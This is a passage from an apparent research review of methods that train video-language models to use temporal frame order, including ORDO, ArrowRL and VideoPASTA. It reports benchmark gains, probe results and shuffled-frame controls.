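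On TOMATO's questions about speed, training on shuffled clips taught Qwen3.5-9B that "accelerating" and "decelerating" are common answers, but not how to tell which was correct. The original model gave one of these answers 9% of the time. After training on either shuffled or ordered clips, it did so about two thirds of the time. When it gave one of these answers, the model trained on shuffled clips was right 55% of the time, compared with 96% for the model trained on ordered clips.

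### Evidence that the trained models use order

Several checks suggest that ORDO changed how the models use frames. On TOMATO, shuffling the test frames lowered the original Qwen3.5-9B's score by 8.8 points and the ORDO-trained version's by 29.0, leaving both near 25%. On questions with a reversed partner, the trained model gave the reversed answer to reversed clips 54.5% of the time, up from 19.9% before training.

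The researchers chose the six kinds of clip with the four main benchmarks in mind, so gains on other benchmarks are more convincing. On TimeBlind, which requires four correct answers about each pair of clips, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 25.0% to 42.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B from 20.2% to 33.3%. In TimeBlind's own frame-rate tests, Qwen3-VL-235B scored at most 35.0%. People pass 98.2% of the pairs. On Vinoground's text test, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 76.2% to 83.9%.

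After training, Qwen3.5-9B's answers reflected speed information that the model had previously encoded but not used. Its accuracy in choosing between speeding up and slowing down rose from chance to 90%. A linear probe on the final token, where the speed signal had faded by the last layer before training, was now 85% accurate. In Molmo2-8B, training raised the accuracy of probes on the video tokens from 61% to 86%.

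It is less certain how much the strict criterion itself contributes. In one variant, the researchers let static cues reveal many of the labels, for example by linking a clip's length to the object's speed, while other clips still required temporal order. This variant raised the average by 5.7 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 4.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 7.6 and 4.9 for ORDO. Questions that needed no temporal order changed the average by +1.9 and −1.4 points. A dataset therefore seems to need a good share of order-dependent labels, but static cues that reveal the rest seem to reduce the gains less than the theory might suggest.

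The method can also use real footage. The researchers took segments of steady movement from real videos, varied the playback speed so the movement sped up or slowed down, and played them forward or backward. Training on these clips raised Qwen3.5-9B's average by 2.9 points, less than the synthetic clips did. But accuracy on MotionBench's questions about counting repeated actions fell by 4 to 9 points, about as much as after training on shuffled clips.

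### Reversed videos and preferred answers

Other methods use order as a signal without controlling what the labels reveal. ArrowRL, from *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025), is a version of GRPO with two rewards. One favours answers that differ from the model's answer to the same video played backwards. The other favours answers close to a reference answer, so that the model can't earn the first reward by writing something irrelevant. The first reward makes sense for a video of an egg breaking but, like Liang and colleagues' remedy, it can work against the correct answer when a question doesn't depend on order.

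Luan and colleagues trained models on a related task, telling whether a clip runs forwards or backwards. The models never learned the task, and the four-benchmark average rose by only 0.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B. This is weak evidence against ArrowRL, because the comparison used a different reward and clips of steady movement, which may look just as natural in reverse. Training the models to put three shuffled segments back in order raised the average by 3.0 and 2.9 points, and training on existing synthetic motion data from another method, SynRL, raised it by 2.4 and 0.9.

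*VideoPASTA* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2025) used DPO, the preference training method that Liang and colleagues extended. The model being trained writes both the preferred and the rejected answers. It writes the preferred answers from densely sampled frames. It writes the rejected ones from one frame per second, with instructions to make a specific mistake, such as describing successive actions as simultaneous, misplacing objects, or breaking the link between distant scenes. A language model checks that each rejected answer contradicts the preferred one. The final set had 7,020 pairs.

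Four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters improved on all seven benchmarks tested after training that contrasted preferred answers with wrong ones. On TempCompass, Qwen2.5-VL gained 0.6 points and the other three gained 2.3 to 3.6. Supervised training on the preferred answers alone changed most scores by less than half a point, so the contrast with the wrong answers mattered.

However, the gains are weak evidence that the models use temporal information better. They were about as large on VideoMME (1.9 to 4.1 points), where few questions depend on order. The main results also don't include tests with shuffled frames or without video. The deliberately wrong answers may differ from good ones in style or plausibility, so a model could learn to avoid them from the text alone.
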